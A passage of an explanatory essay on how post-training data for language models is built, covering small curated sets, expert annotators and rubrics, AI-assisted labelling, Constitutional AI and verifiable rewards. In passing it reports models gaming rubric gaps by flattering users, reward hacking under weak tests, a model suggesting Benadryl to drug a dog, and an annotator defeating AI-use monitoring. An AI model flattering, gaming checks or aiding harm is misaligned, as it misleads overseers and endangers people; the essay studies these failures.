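| Before training | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| After the small set | 50.0% (1,000 examples) | 57.1% (817 examples) |
| After larger sets | 53.3% (59,000) | 50.2% (114,000); 6.5% (100,000) |

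The gains are large, even allowing for the ten-point disagreement about the model's starting score. The comparison with larger sets is less certain. With 30 problems, the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem, and Muennighoff and colleagues' 95% interval for the advantage of the full set runs from −13 to +20 points. The larger sets in the LIMO comparison came from other projects, so they differed in quality as well as size. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it reached 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that.

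Part of s1's reputation comes from a separate finding that its accuracy rises when it has more time to reason. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes this pattern mainly to cutting the reasoning short at the low end, and reports it in models whether or not they were trained on reasoning traces. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the 1,000 examples.

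The starting model is a bigger problem for the argument. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's own post-training, so the small sets added to that work rather than replacing it. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model on the LIMO set, it reached only 10.0%. They credit the 47-point gap to the newer model's better pretraining in mathematics and code. But both were chat models, and their post-training may have differed too.

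These experiments are good evidence that a small, well-chosen set can bring out a great deal of ability in a model. They do little to show that careful human reading of the examples matters, since nearly half the s1 traces were wrong and the method still worked.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested models on tasks with checkable answers instead of asking which reply people liked. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells labelled data and so has an interest in the answer. They trained Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

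P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, taking a model from 20% to 32%, and another tenfold increase would take it to 50%. The returns diminish, and the curve has to bend before 100%, but in these experiments it did not flatten after the first thousand examples.

An analysis of the errors suggests why LIMA seemed to need so little training data. The models learned most of what they would learn about the required format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more. After 100 examples, many of their solutions were well organised but wrong, and a quick reader could have missed the errors.

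Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA set and another on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. On a standard test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5% right. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. A preference test can therefore reward the chatty style that the LIMA examples teach and fail to detect a difference in mathematical accuracy. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

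The better mathematics model also trained on just 1,000 examples, which is a fair point in favor of small sets, but those examples were all of one kind of problem. If every skill needs its own thousand examples, a general assistant needs a large dataset.

The claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining also needs qualifying. Raghavendra and colleagues trained a model on 100 news events from after its pretraining, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. But the exercise was narrow, and the result is consistent with the hypothesis that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

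*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) examines two much larger open collections of demonstrations, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, each with about a million examples. The researchers had a Llama model grade every prompt and answer for quality, then used the grades to build a smaller mixture of 808,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.6% over 14 benchmarks after training on the mixture, compared with 51.4% for SmolTalk and 50.3% for Tülu 3. The researchers conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but a 0.2-point lead over SmolTalk is weak evidence for that, and 808,000 examples are far more than a small team could read.

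Their preliminary tests are more informative about size. Before any training on these demonstrations, the model averaged 41.7%. A representative tenth of Tülu raised that to 48.1%, and a tenth of SmolTalk raised it to 48.9%. In both cases, 10% of the data produced about three-quarters of the gain from the full collection. The other 90% still made a meaningful difference, raising the Tülu model's score on school mathematics, for example, from 66% to 74%.

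Choosing only the best-graded examples produced a trial mixture of about 80,000 in which information-seeking requests made up 12%, compared with 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. The Llama model trained on this mixture did worse on coding and instruction following than it had with unfiltered samples of either collection. Adding back about 3,000 examples from the neglected categories recovered some of the coding loss, but instruction following got slightly worse. A curator who keeps only excellent examples can therefore change what the dataset covers without meaning to.

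### What a small set does to bias

People can read a small set in full. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, which is roughly a working week of steady reading. Curators can also balance the subjects by hand. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says LIMA's approach also lowers the risk of bias, because fewer but more diverse examples are less likely to be lopsided. But Zhou and colleagues, who created LIMA, didn't measure this kind of bias, and there are reasons to expect a higher risk instead.

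When a dataset has fewer writers, each one has more influence on it. Suppose ten people write equal shares of a dataset, and one of them ends every medical answer by telling the reader to see a doctor. That habit appears in a tenth of the medical answers. With a thousand writers, it would appear in one in a thousand, unless others shared it. A model trained on a small group's writing can therefore learn personal quirks that would mostly cancel out in a large, mixed group. Quirks don't cancel out in a large dataset either if a single model wrote most of it.

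The 80 texts show how much can depend on a few people's decisions. The OpenAI researchers based the intended behaviour largely on American and international human rights law and on Western social movements. They worked on a customer's request for respectful behaviour, and afterwards listed as an open question who should be consulted about such a dataset. Reading all 80 texts would confirm that they expressed the chosen values, but wouldn't show whether people elsewhere would have chosen different values.

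A small set can also miss rare cases. If one request in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Curators can add rare cases on purpose, but only the ones they think of. Zhou and colleagues included 13 training prompts that called for a full or partial refusal. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without being noticed, the model suggested Benadryl. This failure probably came from a missing example rather than a bad one, so rechecking the existing examples would not have prevented it.

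The test prompts may have had the same gaps as the training prompts. One group of the researchers wrote 200 of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts, and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were in contact and that the data show "certain shared priors". If neither group thought of a kind of request, it would be missing from that part of the test, and the researchers couldn't use those prompts to check whether the other 800 training examples had prepared the model for it.

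Even if the hypothesis is true, annotators' biases can still do harm, because the manner that demonstrations teach includes whether to guess, hedge, flatter or refuse. Schulman worries about one such habit, that of annotators who always give a definite answer. If 1,000 examples can set a model's manner everywhere, a bad habit in those examples can spread just as widely. Small datasets have sometimes changed models far more broadly than their makers expected.

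### What would decide the question

Part of the dispute is about words, since neither "knowledge" nor "format" has an agreed boundary. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. They then ask how long the program has to be if it can use a pretrained model:

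information in the model about the task = length without the model − length with the model

A program that solves school mathematics from scratch would presumably be enormous. One that can use a language model might need only a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small adjustment to the model's weights. Restated this way, the hypothesis is that access to the model makes many otherwise complex tasks of practical interest simple.

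In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes, close to the size of OpenAI's 80 texts, could bring models to strong performance on some of the tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but far shorter programs reached the same level after post-training. These results give both sides some support, since pretraining made the performance possible and post-training made it much easier to reach.

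Nobody can compute the shortest program, so researchers can only report the shortest they have found. A short program that raised a purely pretrained model to the level of a fully post-trained one across a wide range of tasks would confirm the hypothesis. Repeated failure to find one would support the critics but not prove them right.

Even that success might not reduce the need for annotators, because the measure includes only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. If developers collected 100,000 labels, had people check them, trained a model on them, and compressed the resulting change in the model into a few kilobytes, the hypothesis would still hold.

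The deciding experiment would take a model with no post-training and compare the results of training it on the best hand-checked set of 1,000 examples with those of training it on a full modern corpus. The tests would score correctness as well as preference, and would include rare requests from people who had no contact with the curators. If the small set did as well as the corpus, annotators could stop trying to cover everything and concentrate on those thousand examples. If it matched the corpus in style but did worse on correctness or rare requests, Raghavendra and colleagues' objection would stand, and people or automated systems would have to check the rest of the data.

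## The view that human curation can grow with experts, rubrics and AI help

If a thousand hand-checked examples can't teach a model everything a general assistant needs, people have to influence far more data than they can read. Optimists about human curation think people can do this by using their time better. In InstructGPT's training, annotators who usually had no specialist knowledge ranked a few answers at a time, and each ranking applied only to those answers. A developer could instead hire a subject expert, ask her for criteria that apply to every later answer, and leave routine comparisons to a model that learns from her decisions.

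### Experts in place of crowds

Expert knowledge would make a large difference to the earlier example of annotators who could check only 30% of their pairs, where the correct answer won 49.5% of comparisons. If specialists could check 90% and nothing else changed, the correct answer would win

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

or 88.5% of the time.

AI developers buy expert knowledge from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that some of these recruits earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

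Alice Chiao, one of Mercor's physicians, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes how she questions models about situations from her own practice. Sometimes she asks as a patient would, for instance whether a feverish child should see a doctor, and sometimes she uses the jargon of an intake form. She steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. It takes a doctor to judge whether an answer is alarmist, because the symptoms may justify the alarm.

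Lawyers and finance specialists grade a model's attempts at small pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a financial memo, according to Fortune (2026). *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 annotators, describes more elaborate projects, in which teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary firm and write a hundred or more documents for it, such as slide decks and meeting notes. Another team then looks for tasks in this setting that a model fails. Developers sometimes want only "stumpers", the annotators' word for prompts that the current model fails on. This is a sensible use of expert time, since a model learns little from tasks it already does well.

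Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that the company hires more software engineers than any other kind of expert, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Yet AI developers need people least for routine checks in programming, because a computer can run the code. According to Dzieza, much of the industry exists because other professions have no equivalent test, and developers are paying professionals to write one.

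Mercor's own figures suggest a very large supply of hours. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Its website claimed about $2 million a day in January, at an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Fortune. If that average still held in August, $4 million would buy about 46,500 hours a day. The 40 or so annotators behind InstructGPT, working eight hours each, would have supplied 320. These figures are loose, since Foody told CNN in February only that the company paid out more than $1 million a day, but the growth is real even if they are off by half.

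Pay varies widely around the average. Fortune found listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. A dermatologist can earn as much as $250, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026), and the top rate is $1,000, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Among the lower rates, Dzieza reports that Mercor closed a project in which about 5,000 people had tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job for $16.

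The high rates suggest that some specialists are hard to find, but experts in general don't seem to be scarce. Mercor claims to accept just 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and Dzieza's annotators describe rushing to claim tasks before they ran out. Practising specialists' time is a tighter limit. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* (2026) mentions a San Francisco doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week on hospital night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. She is valuable partly because she still practises, so Mercor can't simply hire her full time.

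Experts may also lack the time to give each task their full attention. Nearly every annotator Dzieza spoke to at Mercor said demands grew during a project while time and pay shrank. One retail specialist, whose job was to find requests that models failed, had her target time per task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A hurried doctor might approve wrong answers she would otherwise catch, and Wen and colleagues' annotators probably did the same.

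### One rubric for many answers

An expert can apply her judgement to answers she never reads by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for one task. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, whose company sells rubrics, argues that AI developers need rubrics more than raw text.

Suppose a physician takes two hours to write a rubric, and a judge model (a language model that grades answers in place of a person) applies it to 1,000 answers. That is about 7 seconds of her time per answer. Grading them all herself, at five minutes each, would take her about 83 hours.

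How much expert time a rubric saves depends on how many answers the model writes to its prompt. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about eight answers per prompt, so a rubric that took two hours to write would take 15 minutes per answer, which is slower than reading the answers. A training run that samples 50 answers to each prompt and goes through its prompts 20 times would produce 1,000 answers per prompt, but they would all be attempts at the same task. Rubrics increase the number of answers an expert can supervise much more than the range of subjects, because a new prompt usually needs new criteria.

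OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that experts can write rubrics for thousands of prompts. For this benchmark, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. If writing the criteria for each conversation took two hours, the total would be 10,000 hours, or about 38 per physician. The researchers built HealthBench to test models, but a developer can also use rubric scores as rewards in training.

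Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid:

score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / sum of all the positive points available

For example, a rubric for responding to a patient with chest pain might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for naming other warning signs and 5 for plain language, and deduct 8 for suggesting that the patient wait and see. A plainly worded answer that recommends an ambulance but names no warning signs would score 15/20, or 75%. If it also suggested waiting, it would score 7/20, or 35%.

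In HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. Arora and colleagues compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on a set of criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. They used macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and the criteria it doesn't. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and did better than the average physician on five of the seven themes. Using a model as the grader therefore seems to lose little, but this is partly because physicians agreed with one another on only about 55% to 75% of these decisions.

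HealthBench also offers a reason to ask experts for criteria instead of answers. Answers that physicians wrote without a model's help scored well below those of recent models. Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models, but not those from April 2025 models. A physician may still know what a good answer should contain after models have become better at writing it. Another explanation for the result is that the rubrics favour long, exhaustive answers that doctors don't normally write.

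The main danger of a rubric is that its author will leave something out. An annotator comparing two answers can notice a fault she didn't expect, but a judge model awards points only for what is in the rubric, so the author has to think of faults beforehand.

Suppose the model writes a second answer to the patient with chest pain. It meets all three positive criteria but also invents a survival statistic. The rubric has no criterion for invented statistics, so this answer scores 100%, while the shorter, accurate one scores 75%. By the formula for the ideal trained model, with β at 0.1, this gap of 0.25 means that training multiplies the flawed answer's probability relative to the accurate one's by about 12. Grading 1,000 answers instead of ten doesn't help, because the judge model misses the same fault every time, which turns the rubric author's omission into a systematic bias.

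In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and saw models exploit gaps of this kind. Their models learned to open by praising the user's question and to comment on the quality of their own answers. The researchers examined the outputs, wrote a further rubric against these habits, and used it in later training. This is how an optimist would want the process to work, with people reading a sample of answers and correcting the criteria for all of them. However, reviewers can easily spot flattery in a sample, whereas they would have to check a statistic to discover that it was invented.

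Several people writing a rubric will usually leave out less than one person would. According to Gold, Mercor's experts write their rubrics after consulting others in their field, which should catch individual lapses but not blind spots that a whole profession shares. Consultation also can't settle matters of taste. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics. Their rubrics might well make a model funnier, but mainly to people who enjoy the Lampoon. Foody concluded that the company needed experts on how humour varies from place to place.

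### Extending human labels with models

Rubrics still require someone to write criteria for each task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried to extend human decisions to more data by having models apply them to similar cases. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million for training their reward models.

The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. Annotators verified some of these, and language models labelled the rest. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and tested whether it predicted the annotators' choices. They then searched for new pairs that resembled the ones it found difficult. If p is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, then

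new pairs to find = 8 when p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Each pair that the reward model got wrong led to eight similar ones. A pair it got right with a probability of 0.6 led to four, and one it got right with a probability of 0.95 led to one. Several language models labelled these new pairs by vote, after seeing examples of how annotators had decided similar cases. The annotators' decisions thus guided both the choice of new pairs and how the models labelled them.

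People did no labelling in the second stage. The researchers kept the existing label for each remaining pair if the reward model gave it more than an even chance of being right. Otherwise, the language models labelled the pair, again guided by human-verified examples. The researchers also trained a second reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to filter out doubtful labels. These checks can catch a label that departs from what the annotators taught the models, but not an error shared by the original label, the reward models and the annotators.

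The best of the main reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Of the models compared, the best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The quantity of data alone doesn't explain the gain. In tests with an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best. The curation also seems to have identified many reversed labels. When Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6.

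Liu and colleagues also tested how much the annotators contributed, using only the first round. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1. A separate experiment gave the same annotators different amounts of help:

| What the annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
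| Also notes and guidelines for each pair, written by a model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, frontier models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and the researchers had found that the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is too small to mean much. The best evidence for this view of curation is that people and models achieved a good deal together, though each achieved little alone.

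It is weaker evidence for the value of human judgement itself. The last row combines several tools, and its extra gain might come mostly from the search engine, which annotators had to use when checking facts, or from the frontier models. No set-up gave a model the same tools without an annotator. If one had worked equally well, the annotators would have added cost without improving the results.

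### Sending people the hard cases

A developer with limited annotator time can also choose which pairs annotators check. Suppose a judge model labels a million pairs and gets 10% of them wrong, and annotators have time to correctly relabel 50,000. If they choose pairs at random, they correct about 5,000 errors, and the error rate falls to 9.5%. If the developer can instead select 50,000 pairs of which half are mislabeled, relabeling them corrects 25,000 errors and lowers the rate to 7.5%.

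In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a method for choosing which pairs of responses people should label and which a model should label. They collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, and used the results to predict which mixtures would work best. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on only human or only model labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because models handle simple prompts well enough and annotators also struggle with the hardest ones.

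That method depends on cases where human labels improve the reward model. If people and models both approve the same fluent falsehood, the results give no reason to send similar pairs to people, and sending them would achieve nothing unless annotators had help seeing the fault.

Critique models, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, are meant to provide that help by pointing out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers therefore knew of at least one real bug in each program and could judge a critique by more than how convincing it sounded. They trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

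On code with naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports, so the model found most of the errors and people mainly rejected false alarms. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless, and most of that data was unrelated to code.

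Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) have since reduced the human role further in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper on mathematical proofs. Experts first graded proofs as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. A verifier can correctly predict a low grade but list faults that the proof doesn't have, so they trained another model to check that the faults were real. After they added this check to the verifier's training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

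They then had the verifier examine each new proof many times. A proof was graded automatically if enough of the reported faults were confirmed on checking, or if no valid fault was found. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the experts entirely. Because expert grades had trained the verifier, the experts' knowledge was applied even to proofs they never graded. Proofs are unusually suited to this method because each step follows from earlier ones and a fault in one step can often be confirmed. Medical advice is less suited to it because advice can be bad without containing an identifiable faulty step.

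### What "human-verified" means when annotators use AI

Skywork's annotators could ask frontier models for help but were not allowed to rely on them completely, and they remained responsible for the final decision. Liu and colleagues say they "still consider this process 'human annotation'", which is a reasonable use of the term, and they are open about it. But "human-verified" then means that a person accepted the label, and she may not have reached the same conclusion without the model.

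Other annotators use models against the rules. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, and employees told Dzieza that screening out AI-written work is a constant battle. The retail specialist whose time limit had fallen to three and a half hours turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for a prompt that would defeat them. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. A Mercor spokeswoman said in the Mint report that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

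These accounts don't show how common the practice is. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. The summaries written with models were good but unusually similar to one another. Expert annotators may behave differently. They have more to lose if a company catches them, but models have also become far more useful for their work since 2023.

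Even a moderate rate of secret AI use would matter where annotators are supposed to catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of pairs, and annotators working independently catch 80% of those errors, leaving 2% of pairs mislabeled. If 30% of the annotators secretly accept the same model's labels, the group catches only 56% of the errors, leaving 4.4% of pairs mislabeled. Agreement between annotators would probably rise, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

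Companies can't always be sure who is doing the work, either. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* (2026) reports that, according to five former Mercor employees, there had been suspicions since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities. Colleagues reportedly considered them among the best at programming tasks. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and says its detection systems lead the industry. If the suspicions were right, these workers had false credentials but apparently did excellent work, so checking credentials would have been a poor way to judge the quality of their labels.

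Testing the labels themselves would be more informative. A developer could borrow the method behind CriticGPT and mix in pairs with planted errors that frontier models miss. An annotator who catches these errors contributes something the models don't, whether or not she consulted one.

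## The view that models should produce and label the data

Some developers conclude that models should openly write and label the examples, because an annotator who secretly copies a chatbot's labels makes a dataset more expensive without adding human judgement. People would write the principles, choose the starting questions and build automatic checks.

Developers already use models to produce most of their demonstrations. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book, adds that models can supply preference labels for a fraction of what human labels cost. In its account, people still set objectives and supply known correct answers.

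### Constitutional AI

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Manning calls it the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them, first to make demonstrations and then to label preference pairs.

To make a demonstration, developers take a prompt that is likely to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help reading a partner's private messages. A model that people have already trained to be helpful might respond with a list of spyware. The developers show the model its answer and one of the principles, and ask for a critique. The model writes that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy, and the developers ask for a revision that fixes the problem. They can repeat the cycle with other principles. They then train the model on many demonstrations,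 each pairing an original prompt with its last revision.

For the preference pairs, the newly trained model writes two answers to a prompt. A judge model reads both alongside a principle and gives a probability that each is better. Developers train a reward model on these probabilities and use it for reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This second half is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

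If the judge model gives answer A a probability of 0.7, the reward model learns the same gap in scores between the two answers as it would if 70 of 100 annotators had chosen A. But the annotators' split gives developers some information about how people differ, while the 0.7 reflects only one model's uncertainty. If that model has an odd preference, the labels include no other judgments to offset it.

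Having a model label data according to a written constitution makes the labelling instructions easier to correct. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own guidelines had led annotators to reward hedging. To fix that, they would have had to rewrite the guidelines and pay people to redo the comparisons, whereas a developer using a constitution can change a sentence and have the model relabel the data overnight.

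In Anthropic's original experiments, however, the model judged only which answer was less harmful, and human annotators still labelled which was more helpful. The judge model had also learned what words like "harmful" mean from human writing. Annotators' biases could therefore still reach the new model indirectly, which would make them harder to trace.

### What people still do in an open pipeline

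Most developers don't publish their post-training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. It used Dolci, the successor to its Tülu 3 collection, to train its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes in detail how the researchers built Dolci Think, the version for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Stage | Size | Who writes the answers | What decides which answers are good |
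|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.27 million | Mostly the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Automatic tests and filters |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model's answer always wins |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | The model in training | Automatic checks, or a judge model for open-ended chat |

People mainly contributed questions. Three of the sources, WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, consist of prompts from chatbot users and volunteers, and they account for about 8% of the demonstrations. People probably wrote some of the maths and coding problems too, but the researchers made many examples from these. The largest maths source has some 753,000 examples but only about 47,000 questions, because each question has 16 answers. Models wrote many of the other prompts. In the Tülu 3 method, for instance, a model reads a short description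 of an imaginary person and writes a request that this person might make.

Dolci Think uses nearly 99,000 prompts from Aya, the dataset that fluent speakers wrote by hand, but has DeepSeek R1 write new answers with reasoning. This is reasonable if the aim is to teach reasoning, since the volunteers didn't write out theirs. It also replaces an Igbo speaker's answer with one from a model that may be worse at Igbo.

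For one large set of Python problems, the researchers had QwQ-32B write up to 16 programs per problem and had GPT-4.1 write a set of tests. They kept the programs that passed.

The preference pairs involve even less judgement. In Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt and a judge model compared the results. For Dolci Think, the researchers skipped the comparison and paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model of the same family, about fifty times smaller, always labelling the strong model's answer as better. They call this delta learning, because the useful information is in the difference between the two answers. Their model had got worse when they trained it to imitate more of the strong model's answers, but it improved when they paired those same answers with bad ones. At the larger of the two model sizes, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.0% on the 2024 AIME and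 from 75.8% to 81.9% on a coding benchmark, though accuracy at following precise instructions fell by about three points.

Nobody has to read anything to produce these labels, but some of them will be wrong. Suppose the strong model solves 80% of the problems and the weak one 20%, independently of each other. Only the strong model is right on 64% of the pairs. Only the weak model is right on 4%, and there the label is backwards. On the remaining 32%, both are right or both are wrong, and the label mostly rewards other distinguishing features of the strong model, such as its tone or favourite phrases.

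The researchers used their own judgement to choose sources and write filters. They removed reasoning that broke off or repeated itself, examples that mentioned other developers' models, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with what they considered Chinese political values. They could filter for political bias because they knew QwQ and DeepSeek R1 were Chinese models and expected the models' opinions to carry over along with their mathematics.

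Dolci's developers trained a series of small test models to decide how much of each source to use. They began with 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one source at a time, and compared benchmark scores. Adding the persona prompts, for example, raised the score on one instruction-following test from 35.7% to 70.4%. They also ran what they call "vibe tests", in which they asked the candidate models informal questions and judged the replies themselves. People therefore examined the trained models more than the data, and other researchers have since found defects in Dolci.

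People still set a few examples by hand. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) breaks down the version of Dolci for models that answer directly. That version has 2.1 million demonstrations, of which 69 are marked "hardcoded", presumably set answers to questions such as who made the model.

### Writing the check instead of the label

On some tasks, a developer can use a verifiable reward instead of a human or model judge. A person supplies a known answer or a rule, and a program checks each of the model's attempts against it.

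The checks in *Olmo 3* are simple. For mathematics, a program tidies up the model's final answer, uses algebra software to check whether it equals the reference answer, and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs the tests and returns either the share that pass or 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Instructions such as "use fewer than 100 words" each have a small checking program. Only open-ended chat, where no such program exists, goes to a judge model.

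The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training compares them with one another:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the researchers drop the group because the model can't learn from it.

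This offers some protection against random errors in the answer key, but not against mistakes that the model is inclined to share. Suppose a typing error changes the reference answer from 4,127 to 4,172. None of the model's eight attempts will match it, so all of them score 0 and the group drops out. But suppose the person who wrote the answer was misled by the question in a way that also misleads the model one time in eight. The attempt that repeats the mistake then scores 1 and gets +0.875, the strongest reward available, while the seven correct attempts get −0.125 each.

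The Olmo researchers dropped InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model. They call this common practice and say it did not lead the model to over-exploit the reward. That is plausible when the model is rewarded for correct answers to maths problems, which leaves little to exploit. It is riskier with a weaker check, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests.

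The researchers later continued one run from 750 steps to 2,300. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 47.6% to 68.1% on a hard test of instruction following. Over the same period, the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, fell from 74.2% to 69.1%. Training used exact checks for the two skills that improved, but only a judge model for chat.

Verifiable rewards are the strongest part of the case for taking people out of labelling. When a program scores an answer by reading only the final number, an annotator's preference for confident prose can't affect the score. But this doesn't work for every task, since nobody has written a program that can tell whether a condolence letter is kind or a legal strategy is wise. *Synthetic Data* presents rubrics as the way to extend this kind of training to such tasks, but a judge model then has to apply the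 criteria, and its biases affect the scores.

### Choosing everything a model reads

Supporters of synthetic data also make a safety argument that extends beyond post-training. Today's models learn first from the web, which contains fraud, cruelty and advice on making weapons. Post-training discourages a model from using this material but doesn't remove it, and users can sometimes recover it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training. If models wrote the entire corpus under developers' direction, developers could leave the dangerous material out, so users couldn't recover it this way. Developers would also know which step of the process had produced each example, so in principle they could audit the whole corpus. They could even make the data slightly false, for example by describing security holes that don't exist, and watch whether the model tried to use them.

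It is uncertain how much of this would work. A model that knows enough chemistry may be able to devise a poison it has never read about. And knowing where each example came from isn't enough to tell what a model will learn from a billion of them combined.

Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, developed a detailed version of the idea for future systems at least as capable as people. He proposed to "train entirely on a synthetic dataset that always shows the AI acting aligned", by which he meant acting for the well-being of all humanity. He reasoned that a model trained on human writing also learns human selfishness, and that later training can make selfish behaviour rare but can't remove the model's ability to act selfishly.

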